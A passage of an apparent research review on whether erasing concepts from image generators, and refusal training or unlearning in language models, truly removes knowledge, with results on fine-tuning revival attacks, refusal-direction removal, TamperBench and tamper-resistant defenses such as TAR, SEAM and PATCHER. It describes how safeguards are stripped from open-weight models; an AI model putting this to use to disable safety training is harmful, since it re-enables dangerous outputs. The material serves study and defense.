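Fine-tuning changes the edited model's weights, unlike learned words, inverted seeds and injected directions. People who download an image generator routinely fine-tune it, for example to make it draw their own pet, so an erased concept can return even when nobody is trying to restore it.

DreamBooth trains the model on a few pictures of one subject and ties that subject to a rare word, such as "sks" in "a photo of sks dog". LoRA, which MACE also uses, trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. Custom Diffusion also ties a new word to a subject but updates only a small part of the network.

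### Training on unrelated pictures

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, used seven methods to erase concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned the edited models on other concepts of the same kind. In one test they erased 100 celebrities and fine-tuned on pictures of different celebrities, and in another they erased cars, ships and birds and fine-tuned on other objects. The table gives the percentage of generated pictures in which a classifier found the erased content. The "unsafe" columns cover prompts that tend to produce images of violence, hate, harassment or self-harm.

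| Method | Celebrities, before | After | Objects, before | After | Unsafe, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 | 95.0 | 19.2 | 99.0 | 54.7 | 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 | 96.5 | 0.0 | 35.5 | – | – |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 | 31.7 | 87.6 |
| SHS | 7.5 | 89.3 | 39.9 | 99.9 | 40.3 | 84.8 |
| SalUn | 36.3 | 93.9 | 83.1 | 91.3 | 84.0 | 87.2 |
| MACE | 4.2 | 39.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 27.5 | 31.9 |
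| UCE | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 64.9 | 67.0 |

The celebrity results are strong evidence that most of these methods only hide a face. Pictures of other people cannot teach a model what Andrew Garfield looks like, so if his face returns, it must have remained in the weights. Deeb and Roger use the same reasoning for language models, training a model on some facts and testing it on others. The object results are weaker evidence, because pictures of trucks could teach a model something about cars.

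A little further training can revive erased concepts. After Suriyakumar and colleagues used MACE to erase ten celebrities from an image generator, some came back within 20 steps of training on 250 pictures. Erased objects also reappeared when the prompt asked for something else. One fine-tuned model drew a car when asked for an airplane.

UCE barely changed in the celebrity and object tests. Suriyakumar and colleagues conjecture that it holds up because it maps the erased name to a more general concept, such as "a person". Training on other names would then do little to change that link. But Pham and colleagues had often used learned words to recover erased objects from UCE models, so an edit can survive benign fine-tuning even when the concept remains in the model.

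George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, also found that fine-tuning revives erased concepts, even with general or unrelated prompts. They trained each edited model on ten concepts in sequence. Some of the ten were related to the erased concept, such as artistic movements close to Van Gogh's style, so training on those may have partly retaught the concept rather than revived it.

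The fine-tuning data in *Erased but Recoverable* was much less related to the erased concepts. After erasing guns, nudity or Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5, the researchers used DreamBooth to train each model for 200 steps on four pictures of a dog. The table shows how often, in percent, ordinary prompts produced the erased concept before and after this training. SPM erases a concept with a small adapter, and Co-Erasing uses pictures of the concept as well as its name. ResAlign and SHACE are designed to survive later fine-tuning.

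| Method | Gun, before | After | Nudity, before | After | Van Gogh, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2 | 24 | 44 | 50 | 2 | 8 |
| UCE | 8 | 10 | 28 | 54 | 2 | 2 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 26 | 30 | 52 | 83 | 32 | 40 |
| SPM | 22 | 24 | 44 | 58 | 42 | 50 |
| Co-Erasing | 0 | 14 | 2 | 30 | 2 | 8 |
| ResAlign | 4 | 8 | 12 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| SHACE | 0 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 |

Four pictures of a dog contain nothing about guns, so the guns that returned came from the edited model. But most of the increases are much smaller than in the celebrity test. Most of the scores are multiples of 2 percent, as they would be with 50 prompts, so some of the differences may amount to one or two pictures. The study doesn't give scores for the unedited model, so it is hard to judge how complete the recovery was. Its nudity test also counts exposed feet, armpits and bellies.

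Tests with ordinary prompts can understate how much fine-tuning revives an erased concept. The prompt search UnlearnDiffAtk got the Co-Erasing model to produce nudity in 12 percent of attempts before the dog training and 77 percent after it. The amount of revival also depends on the fine-tuning method. After ESD had erased guns, the rate at which ordinary prompts produced them rose from 2 to 24 percent with DreamBooth, but only to 6 percent with LoRA and 10 percent with Custom Diffusion.

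Defenses against adversarial prompts don't necessarily survive benign training. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested one such defense, AdvUnlearn, in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*. On the sexual prompts in I2P, AdvUnlearn cut the share of inappropriate pictures from 36.0 percent to 1.8 percent. After 200 steps of fine-tuning on harmless pictures from DiffusionDB, a public collection of generated images, the share rose to 29.8 percent. AdvUnlearn edits the text encoder, and Li and colleagues fine-tuned that encoder too, to test the worst case. A user who didn't fine-tune the encoder might see less recovery.

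### Why unrelated training undoes an edit

Suriyakumar and colleagues analyze a simplified generator whose denoiser is a single matrix W. They let C stand for the directions that represent the erased concept, and derive a lower bound on how strongly later training changes the weights along those directions:

‖P_C ∇L‖ ≥ 2 √(1 − a_t) × √g

Here ∇L is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, P_C keeps only its component in C, and a_t is the share of the clean picture's signal at noise level t. g measures how much the directions the new pictures push the weights overlap with C. They conclude that any overlap brings back some of the concept.

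The bound supports less than that, because it defines g by the fine-tuning direction that overlaps least with C. If even one direction has no overlap, g is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. The analysis also assumes that the erasure was complete, with nothing left of W in C, so whatever returns in this model has to come from the new pictures. That could explain how pictures of trucks help bring back cars, but it can't explain the return of one particular face.

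Li and colleagues suggest that erasure leaves the model's harmfulness low, but that small changes to the weights in many directions raise it steeply. For small random changes, the expected rise is proportional to the sum of harmfulness's curvatures along all the weights. This is only a rough guide to fine-tuning, which doesn't change weights randomly, but it explains how training unrelated to the concept could still weaken the erasure.

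*Erased but Recoverable* offers a more specific explanation. The model's attention layers consist of many heads, each of which performs the attention calculation with its own part of the weight matrices. The researchers fine-tuned the original model on dogs, cats, backpacks, toy cars and flowers, using DreamBooth, LoRA and Custom Diffusion, and recorded the output of each cross-attention head along the way. For every head they found the eight main directions in which its output varied, and compared them before and after training:

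similarity = ‖U₀ᵀU‖² / 8

U₀ holds the eight directions at the start, and U holds the eight later. The similarity is 1 if the two sets span the same space and 0 if they are perpendicular. If four directions stay the same and four perpendicular ones replace the rest, the similarity is 0.5. The researchers also measured how much the average size of each head's output changed. They call a head stable if its directions and average output size stay nearly constant across all training runs.

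When they fine-tuned models that had already undergone erasure, the outputs of the 30 most stable heads ended up closer to the original model's than those of other heads. They argue that fine-tuning preserves and reuses these heads because the whole model depends on them. If an erasure mainly changes these heads, later training tends to move them back toward their original behavior and undo the erasure. This is plausible, since editing a head that the model uses for every picture makes ordinary pictures slightly worse, and training on ordinary pictures would correct that. But the comparison gives distances only after fine-tuning, so the stable heads may have been close to their original state all along because the erasure hardly changed them.

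### Leaving the stable heads alone

SHACE, the defense proposed in *Erased but Recoverable*, keeps the erasure from changing the 30 most stable heads by setting their gradients to zero at every training step. Its training target is much like ESD's, but it uses a blend of several prompts and generated pictures of the concept.

The researchers compared this with freezing no heads, 30 random heads and the 30 least stable heads. The table gives the percentage of attempts that produced a gun, before and after DreamBooth training on the dog.

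| Frozen heads | Ordinary prompts, before | After | UnlearnDiffAtk, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 34 | 4 | 44 |
| 30 most stable | 0 | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| 30 random | 2 | 4 | 34 | 42 |
| 30 least stable | 0 | 4 | 28 | 38 |

Freezing some heads clearly helps, but for ordinary prompts it doesn't seem to matter which ones. Against UnlearnDiffAtk the stable heads were the best choice, mainly because that model already resisted the attack better before the dog training. After the training, the attack's success rate rose by 6 percentage points, compared with 8 for random heads and 10 for the least stable. So the experiment is much stronger evidence for restricting where an erasure is applied than for the explanation about stable heads.

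SHACE held up in several further tests. Guns appeared for 8 percent of ordinary prompts after 600 steps of dog training, and for 4 percent after training on a person or a vase. The person and vase tests are useful because dogs were among the subjects used to choose the heads. The rate was also 4 percent with BOFT and LoHa, two fine-tuning techniques that were not used to choose the heads. The edited model could still learn the new dog about as well as the original could. A developer has to repeat the search for stable heads for every new base model. According to the paper, SHACE also gives no general guarantee against someone who trains on pictures of the erased concept.

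### Rehearsing the fine-tuning

ResAlign, the method that Li and colleagues propose, simulates later fine-tuning during the erasure. With θ for the edited weights and θ_FT for the weights after the simulated fine-tuning, it minimizes

harm(θ) + a × drift(θ) + b × [harm(θ_FT) − harm(θ)]

The harm term falls as the model gets worse at predicting the noise in explicit pictures, so minimizing it is a form of gradient ascent. The drift term penalizes changes in the model's response to ordinary prompts. The bracketed expression measures the harmfulness that fine-tuning brings back, and a and b set the weight of each term.

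To minimize the bracket, the program has to know how a change in θ would change θ_FT. Tracking this through every training step takes so much memory that one large GPU could handle only three steps. Li and colleagues instead treat θ_FT as the weights θ′ that minimize

fine-tuning loss(θ′) + ‖θ′ − θ‖² / 2γ

The second term keeps the result near the starting point, as short fine-tuning does in practice. For a single weight with γ = 1, moving the starting point by 1 moves the end point by 1 / (1 + h), where h is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. If h is 1, the end point moves by half. Earlier defenses, including the one in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024), rely on the assumption that the end point moves as much as the starting point. When Li and colleagues used that assumption in ResAlign, 16 percent of pictures were inappropriate after training on DiffusionDB, compared with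 7 percent with their own approximation.

Varying the rehearsals mattered even more. On DreamBench++, another harmless data set, the share after fine-tuning was 22.7 percent with no rehearsal and 18.3 percent with one fixed rehearsal. It fell to 3.2 percent when the program varied the simulated data, and to 1.9 percent when it also varied settings such as the learning rate. The simulated data included explicit material, so ResAlign had rehearsed both harmful and benign fine-tuning. The whole procedure took about an hour on one GPU.

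As a side effect, ResAlign's gradient ascent can cover human bodies in generated images with mosaic patterns or muscle-like distortions, sometimes even for harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. Developers can use ESD's training target instead, which gives cleaner images but weaker suppression.

*Erased but Recoverable* compares the two defenses directly. SHACE usually ends with the lower recovery rate, but ResAlign's rate often changes less, and both methods were built to provide that stability. For nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate after DreamBooth training rose from 14 to 26 percent against SHACE and stayed at 38 percent against ResAlign. For Van Gogh, it rose from 10 to 20 percent against SHACE and from 16 to 18 percent against ResAlign. For guns, SHACE did better on both measures, going from 10 to 16 percent while ResAlign went from 36 to 56 percent. The comparison comes from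 SHACE's developers, and Li and colleagues ran their main tests only on sexual content.

### Training on the erased concept itself

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tried to restore concepts directly. They used ESD and UCE to erase ten kinds of object and five painters' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and then fine-tuned the models in two ways. One was DreamBooth with a small set of pictures of the erased concept. The other, called ESD-Attack, reverses ESD's training target:

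target = ε(z, c*, t) + η × [ε(z, c, t) − ε(z, t)]

Here c is the erased concept, such as "a photo of a church", and c* is a related but broader one, such as "a photo of a building". The target adds the difference that the concept makes, whereas ESD subtracts it. In a timing test on the cassette player, 245 seconds of DreamBooth or 369 seconds of ESD-Attack on one consumer GPU were enough to restore the erased concept. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognized the object, averaged over the ten objects.

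| Erasure method | Original model | After erasure | After ESD-Attack | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9 | 0.5 | 76.7 | 47.0 |
| UCE | 74.9 | 11.2 | 48.8 | 58.3 |

For ESD, the reversed training returned recognition of the objects to about its original level. French horns reached 100 percent and churches 74.5 percent, compared with 99.8 and 77 percent for the original model. The results for UCE varied more. Tench reached only 4.5 percent with ESD-Attack, and DreamBooth lowered recognition of golf balls from 68.5 to 15 percent.

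Liu and Zhang conclude that erasure leaves the underlying representations largely intact. How strongly ESD-Attack supports this depends on which model supplies the predictions in the training target. The notation points to the original model, though elsewhere the paper refers to signals within the erased model. Using the original model also makes more sense, because in a model edited with ESD the word "church" already pushes the picture away from churches, and training would reinforce that effect. But if the original model supplies the target, the attack trains the erased model on predictions from a model with the concept fully intact, and would probably also work on a model that had never been trained on images of churches.

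DreamBooth can teach a concept as well as revive it. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, the unedited Stable Diffusion learned a particular dog from five pictures, although its breed was missing from the original training data. The style results in *Erased or Dormant?* also look more like teaching than revival. For Caravaggio, the similarity between the pictures and a description of the style was 0.226 in the original model, 0.099 after ESD and 0.971 after DreamBooth. A model that had only regained its old ability should score close to the original 0.226. However, CLIP similarities between a picture and a text rarely come close to 1, so the scores may not all be on the same scale.

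Defenses against benign fine-tuning help less when the training data contain the erased concept. Li and colleagues mixed explicit pictures into otherwise harmless data. Once a fifth of the pictures were explicit, models protected by most of the older methods produced inappropriate pictures at close to the unedited model's rate. The ResAlign model resisted better. After training on only explicit pictures, with an extra term that pushed the weights away from their starting point, about 24 percent of its pictures were inappropriate, compared with 36 percent for the unedited model. Li and colleagues doubt that perfect resistance is possible, because an attacker can treat recovering the concept as a new learning task.

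*Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) also reports that a relearning attack reverses leading methods based on fine-tuning, and proposes a more robust method. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) tries to make relearning slower, but when the attacker used Adam, a standard training algorithm, its Stable Diffusion models relearned about as easily as models treated with existing methods.

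To tell whether fine-tuning revives an erased concept or teaches it again from scratch, researchers would need to run the same fine-tuning on a model that never saw the concept and compare how quickly each model learns it. None of these studies reports such a baseline. Pham and colleagues did include a left-out-digit control, but it checked only learned words.

A control that is easier to run would use the unedited model and a matched subject absent from its training data, such as a product first sold after the data were collected. Researchers could fine-tune the model on that subject with the same number of pictures and steps, and compare the result with how fully an erased product of the same kind returns. They could also erase 100 celebrities, fine-tune on 50 of them and test whether the other 50 return. That would adapt Deeb and Roger's method to pictures. It would be a harder test than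 Suriyakumar and colleagues' because the fine-tuning would directly counter the erasure without including the tested faces.

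## Refusal training in language models

A language model is a network that predicts the next token of a text. It learns to do this during pretraining on an enormous collection of writing, and picks up much of its content, including some chemistry, biology and computer security that could help someone do harm. Developers then fine-tune this base model into a chat model that follows instructions but declines certain requests. Refusal training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline, using examples that pair a harmful request with a refusal. In preference optimization, a common variant, each request comes with both a refusal and a harmful answer, and training makes the refusal more probable relative to the answer.

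Refusal training teaches a language model when to decline. It rewards the model only for its responses, so the model can succeed by recognizing and declining harmful requests while keeping everything it knows about the subject. ESD left a similar gap in image generators because it set a training target only for the name of the concept being erased. Refusal training could still remove some knowledge as a side effect, but that has to be tested experimentally.

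### A wrapper around intact abilities

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) studied what fine-tuning does to a model's existing abilities, using models small enough to train from scratch. In one task, a model learned to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. It had to count a's in 99.9 percent of the pretraining examples and b's in the rest. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned it to count b's. In one version, every fine-tuning string contained exactly one more b than a, so the model could get every answer right by counting the a's and adding one.

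After this training, the model did badly when asked to count a's. But when Jain and colleagues deleted 5 to 15 neurons, its accuracy on a's recovered and its accuracy on b's fell. A probe could still read the number of a's from the activations. They call the small added computation a "wrapper", which changes the model's output but leaves the old ability in place.

The task makes this result somewhat more likely, because the data contain a shortcut that reuses the old skill. The researchers also studied a related model, writing its counting skill directly into the weights. Fine-tuning did change that model's underlying computation when the shortcut was absent and the learning rate was higher.

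A second experiment, unlike the image studies, includes a control model that never saw the suppressed material. Jain and colleagues pretrained small language models to write children's stories with features such as plot twists, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. The control's pretraining data had no twists. With one of the fine-tuning methods, a classifier found twists in 12 percent of the stories, the same as for the control. After 30 steps of training to bring twists back, it found them in 44 or 56 percent of the fine-tuned models' stories, depending on the learning rate, and in 31 percent of the control's. Nearly all the percentages look like counts out of 16 stories, so the fine-tuned models probably led by two to four stories. The training loss is better evidence, because in the fine-tuned models it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the controls never reached.

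Later work only partly supports the wrapper account. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) collects supporting evidence that about a thousand examples can be enough to make a model follow instructions reliably, and that fine-tuning mostly changes stylistic words while leaving stored facts in place. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reviews contrary findings that performance generally keeps improving beyond the first few examples, and that adjusting only a model's output layer is not enough for good results on school mathematics problems. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested six models that connect pictures with text and found that fine-tuning can also take a model beyond what it learned in pretraining. In one test, training only on the names of things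 briefly raised a score on held-out material from about 13.9 to between 15.6 and 17.7.

These findings are about abilities that fine-tuning adds, so they don't show that refusal training deletes any. But they complicate the evidence from attacks that fine-tune on harmful examples, because such fine-tuning may teach the model new abilities as well as reveal ones it already had.

### The refusal direction

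Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In each model, they found one direction in the activations on which refusal largely depends. Removing it gave the models no new knowledge, but they mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. When the researchers added the direction instead, the models refused harmless requests, such as one to list the health benefits of yoga.

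A single direction cannot contain instructions for anything dangerous, so whatever the models then wrote must have come from their earlier training. Their other abilities barely changed. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, compared with 79.9 percent before. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common falsehoods, fell consistently, by 2.3 points for the same model. Arditi and colleagues suggest this is because its questions come close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

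"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" presents its result as proof that such a direction exists, but leaves open what the direction represents. It might represent harm or danger instead of refusal itself. The paper also notes that the finding may not extend to larger, proprietary models.

Other researchers have since found a more complicated structure, and *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes two of their findings. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, and showed that a model's activations can still mark a request as harmful even after an attack has stopped the model from refusing it.

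*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those made for safety, because the model lacks an ability, or because the request is too vague. Each kind had its own direction, although the safety-related ones were more alike. Yet steering along the different directions led to the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of features that all the refusals share, with further features that shape their style. It also found that several components of refusal remained after a direction was removed. "A single direction" is thus too simple a description of the mechanism, but it still describes fairly well how small a change can shift refusal.

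### Training refusal to last

If such a small change can disable refusal, developers who publish a model's weights need a safeguard that still works after someone modifies the model. Researchers have proposed dozens of safeguards meant to do this.

Circuit breaking works on the activations behind a harmful answer. It trains the model so that its activations on harmful text no longer resemble the original ones, while its activations on ordinary text stay close to their old values. If this works, the model can't complete a harmful answer even when a prompt gets past its refusal. Latent adversarial training (LAT) instead prepares the model for disturbances in its activations. With θ for the weights and δ for a disturbance of limited size, it looks for

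min over θ of [max over δ of loss(θ, activations + δ)]

The loss is low when the model still responds safely. The procedure is adversarial training applied to activations instead of prompts. Both methods mainly defend against hostile prompts.

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) is meant for attackers who can retrain the model. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and minimize

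a × average of L(attack(θ)) + b × retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated fine-tuning attack, and L measures how unsafe the attacked model is. For refusal, L is low if the attacked model still prefers refusals to harmful answers. The retain term adds the model's prediction error on harmless text to the squared distance between its activations on that text and those of the starting model. a and b set how much each part counts. Like ResAlign, TAR simulates fine-tuning, but it makes the simpler assumption that shifting the weights before fine-tuning shifts the weights after it by the same amount.

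When Tamirisa and colleagues used TAR to block access to dangerous knowledge, they first trained the model to make the simulated attacker's error as high as possible. The model learned to raise the error sharply in the first few steps of an attack, but the error then fell again. They then rewarded high entropy instead, which means predictions spread over many possible words, and this gave protection throughout the simulated attack. They assumed an attacker with limited computing power, for example enough for 500 steps, and reported that their safeguards resisted hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

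SEAM tries to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe its central term as the cosine similarity of two gradients:

sim(g_harmful, g_harmless)

Each gradient is the direction in which a change to the weights raises the model's error on that kind of text fastest. Fine-tuning on harmful text moves the weights against g_harmful. For a small step of size s, the error on harmless text then changes by approximately

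−s × ‖g_harmful‖ × ‖g_harmless‖ × sim

SEAM pushes the similarity toward −1, where the two gradients point in opposite directions. If both gradients have length 2 and the step size s is 0.01, each attack step raises the error on harmless text by 0.04. If the similarity were zero, the error would not change. This calculation applies to small steps from the released weights, and the gradients may no longer oppose each other once an attack has moved the weights further. Two other terms in SEAM's training loss raise the model's error on harmful answers and keep its error on refusals low.

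### TamperBench

These defenses have been tested with different attacks, measures and models, so their results are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied the same nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Two of the nine are fine-tuning on harmless data, six are malicious forms of fine-tuning, and one disturbs the activations while the model runs. Five of the models are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct defended with circuit breaking, LAT, TAR and two related methods, CRL and ReFAT. For these five, the study used weights published by the defenses' developers.

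The main measure is StrongREJECT, in which another language model scores each response to a harmful request from 0 to 1. The score depends on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer is, but it doesn't establish that the answer is correct. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, measures general ability.

Hossain and colleagues used a program to try 40 configurations of each attack on each model. They then selected the configuration with the highest harmfulness score among those that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by at most 10 percent of its original value. At least one attack scored above 0.74 on each of the 21 models. The highest scores on the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were between 0.86 and 0.90.

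The search matters because fine-tuning can fail for reasons unrelated to the defense. Badly chosen settings may leave refusal intact or ruin the model, so judging by a single failed attempt would make a weak defense look strong. Taking the best of 40 attempts somewhat overstates what a typical attempt achieves, but a determined attacker can also try repeatedly and keep the best result.

Without the limit on lost ability, the search can select a model that agrees to everything and scores high for harmfulness but is too damaged to be of much use to an attacker. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the limit, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59 to 18 percent.

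The defended models did little better than the undefended one:

| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MMLU-Pro before tampering, in percent | Worst-case harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | about 45 | 0.88 |
| CRL | about 45 | 0.87 |
| TAR | about 18 | 0.76 |

TAR's lower score came with a large drop on MMLU-Pro. Part of the drop came from failing to answer in the requested format, but a more lenient grader raised its score only to 24 percent. The 10 percent limit does not count this loss because it compares each attacked model with the same model before the attack. TAR looked better on a second measure of harmfulness, averaging 0.41 over the malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. It is hard to tell how much of this difference comes from resistance and how much from a general loss of ability.

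Tampering also gives some evidence about what refusal training leaves intact. When Hossain and colleagues tampered with both base models and their chat versions, the Llama 3 chat models typically scored higher for harmfulness than their base models. Refusal rates were similar, but the chat models gave better answers. If refusal training had removed the relevant knowledge, their answers should have been worse. The Qwen3 family showed the reverse, with the chat versions refusing more and answering less well, so some of their training may have had a deeper effect. The added resistance was modest, however, with the 4-billion-parameter chat model still reaching a worst-case score of 0.85, compared with 0.89 for its base version.

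Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised harmfulness, though less. Across the two attacks that used harmless data, harmfulness averaged 0.35 for the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.26 for the CRL version. The harmless data cannot have supplied the harmful answers, just as pictures of a dog cannot have supplied the guns that returned after an image generator trained on them.

In a smaller set of tests, larger models were no safer. Under one malicious form of fine-tuning, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Hossain and colleagues did not test models that had never learned the dangerous material, so the benchmark's conclusions are limited to refusal.

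### Why outside tests give lower numbers

Papers that propose defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful fine-tuning examples. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), even the best methods withstand only several hundred training steps when other teams test them. Ordinary safety training and unlearning methods fail within dozens of steps. Part of the apparent drop may come from the difference in units, because one step usually covers several examples. At eight examples per step, 400 steps amount to 3,200 examples.

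The way developers test their defenses plausibly explains the rest. Fine-tuning attacks can vary in data, length and many other details, and a defense that withstands some combinations can fail against others. Hossain and colleagues showed this by building defenses and tuning them against a deliberately weak attack, with few training steps and little harmful data. With this tuning, a defense named Booster cut the weak attack's harmfulness score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, which a developer who tested only that attack would have reported as a success. Against the full-strength attack, every version of the two defenses they tuned still ended with a score of 0.82 or higher.

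Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses to three models each, using the settings from the original papers. On the two models for which they give the comparison, four defenses left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level. Two others greatly reduced the Llama models' general ability, lowering their MMLU-Pro scores from around 40 percent to between 7 and 9 percent, but the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness.

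The number of training steps is also a poor measure of how difficult an attack is. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data could be a greater obstacle, but according to the paper, it is unclear how much that would slow attackers down.

### Newer defenses

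*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes PATCHER, which rehearses longer attacks than TAR can afford. TAR simulates a new attack for every update to the model. PATCHER simulates one attack of 300 steps, records the total change it makes to the weights, δ, and reuses that change for the next 1,000 updates. During those updates it minimizes

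α × loss(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × loss(θ)

where the loss is the model's error on safe responses to harmful requests. The first term trains the model to keep refusing after someone adds δ to its weights, and the second to refuse as it stands. In the main experiments α is 0.5, so both count equally, and the whole cycle runs 15 times. Rehearsals of only 50 steps gave little protection. Protection improved quickly up to 300 steps and then leveled off.

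The researchers fine-tuned defended versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmful examples from three collections. PATCHER's simulated attacks had used other examples from the first collection. The table gives attack success rates in percent on one set of test requests.

| Defense | Familiar collection | Second collection | Third collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal training | 56.0 | 70.4 | 76.1 |
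| Vaccine | 72.6 | 78.5 | 84.5 |
| Booster | 57.4 | 68.2 | 77.7 |
| TAR | 91.2 | 92.1 | 97.0 |
| PATCHER | 18.2 | 37.1 | 71.4 |

When attacks used familiar data, PATCHER cut their success rate to about a third of the rate for plain refusal training, but it had only a small advantage when they used the third collection. That advantage was larger on two other sets of test requests, where attacks succeeded 15.7 and 57.3 percent of the time, compared with 25.2 and 71.1 percent for plain refusal training. Like AdvUnlearn in image generators, PATCHER protects best against attacks similar to those used in its training.

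TAR did worse than plain refusal training in every column of PATCHER's comparison, although it helped slightly in TamperBench. PATCHER used a much smaller model, so its results may reflect how well TAR transfers to a new setup more than what TAR can do at its best.

*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) combines Vaccine, which makes a model's internal representations less sensitive to disturbance, with Booster, which simulates harmful weight updates and weakens their effect. After an attack on Llama-2-7B, the combination had the lowest score from an automatic content moderator, 0.315. A version with only Booster refused most often, but only 50 percent of the time. The defense that does best on one measure may not do best on the other, because a model can stop refusing and yet write something harmless or useless.

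Kuo and colleagues found that attacks involving no retraining also worked against models safeguarded with TAR or SEAM. Attack success rates rose from generally under 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent. Since these attacks did not train the models on harmful examples, they must have drawn on knowledge that the safeguards had left in the weights. Kuo and colleagues' defense, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), simulates the loss of the refusal direction during training and can be combined with TAR or SEAM. It lowers the success of these attacks by 10 to 20 percent, so the strongest would still succeed most of the time. ReFAT had already used a similar simulation, and the ReFAT model was among those whose refusals broke down in TamperBench.

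## Unlearning dangerous knowledge in language models

Refusal training leaves much of a language model's dangerous knowledge in its weights, and unlearning aims to remove it. Researchers often test unlearning with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are a proxy for knowledge that could help someone make a weapon or attack a computer system. Each question has four options, so a model that has lost the knowledge should score about 25 percent by guessing, while its scores on other subjects should stay about the same.

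### Three training objectives

Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. It minimizes

−L_forget + α × L_retain

where each L is the model's prediction error on that text and α sets how much the retain set counts. At α = 0 this is plain gradient ascent. Since the error on the forget set can grow without limit, the first term never stops pushing, and long training can ruin the model. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning, describe a gentler variant, negative preference optimization (NPO). If r is the probability of a forget-set text now, divided by its probability before unlearning, NPO at its simplest setting minimizes the average of 2 log(1 + r). This falls from 1.39 at r = 1 to 0.02 at r = 0.01, so once a text has become improbable, there is little left to gain by pushing further.

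Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) scrambles the model's activations on dangerous text. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, write its forgetting term as the average of

‖h(t) − c × u‖²

where h(t) is the list of activations for token t at a chosen layer, u is a random direction picked once at the start, and c sets its length. Training pulls the activations toward the same meaningless target whatever the dangerous text is about, so later layers receive little they can use. A second term keeps the activations on harmless text close to their old values.

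The third method trains the model on wrong answers. For example, Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, and a quiz might offer 1971, 1973 and 1978 as wrong answers. The developer writes a statement for each wrong year and trains the model on all three in the ordinary way. The model can learn to give these years by overwriting the fact, or by keeping it and avoiding the correct year.

Ren and colleagues classify gradient ascent and its variants as attempts to remove knowledge, and RMU and training on wrong answers as attempts to suppress it. These categories describe what developers intend, but the methods have turned out more alike in tests than the categories suggest.

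### Retraining on some facts and testing the rest

To look for hidden knowledge, Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on four fifths of the forgotten facts and checked whether accuracy rose on the remaining fifth, which was independent of the rest.

They used four collections of facts:

| Collection | Content | Where the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Events of the 20th century and their dates | Pretraining |
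| MMLU | Exam questions, grouped into ten categories with little in common | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | WMDP questions on biology and security, without near-duplicates | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Invented people and their birth years | Fine-tuning before the test |

The third collection, WMDP, took the most work because some of its questions test a skill, such as working out what a piece of code returns, and many pairs of questions depend on the same fact. Strict filtering left 785 of the 3,260 questions. In each run, the attacker retrained the model on 628 of these and tested it on the other 157.

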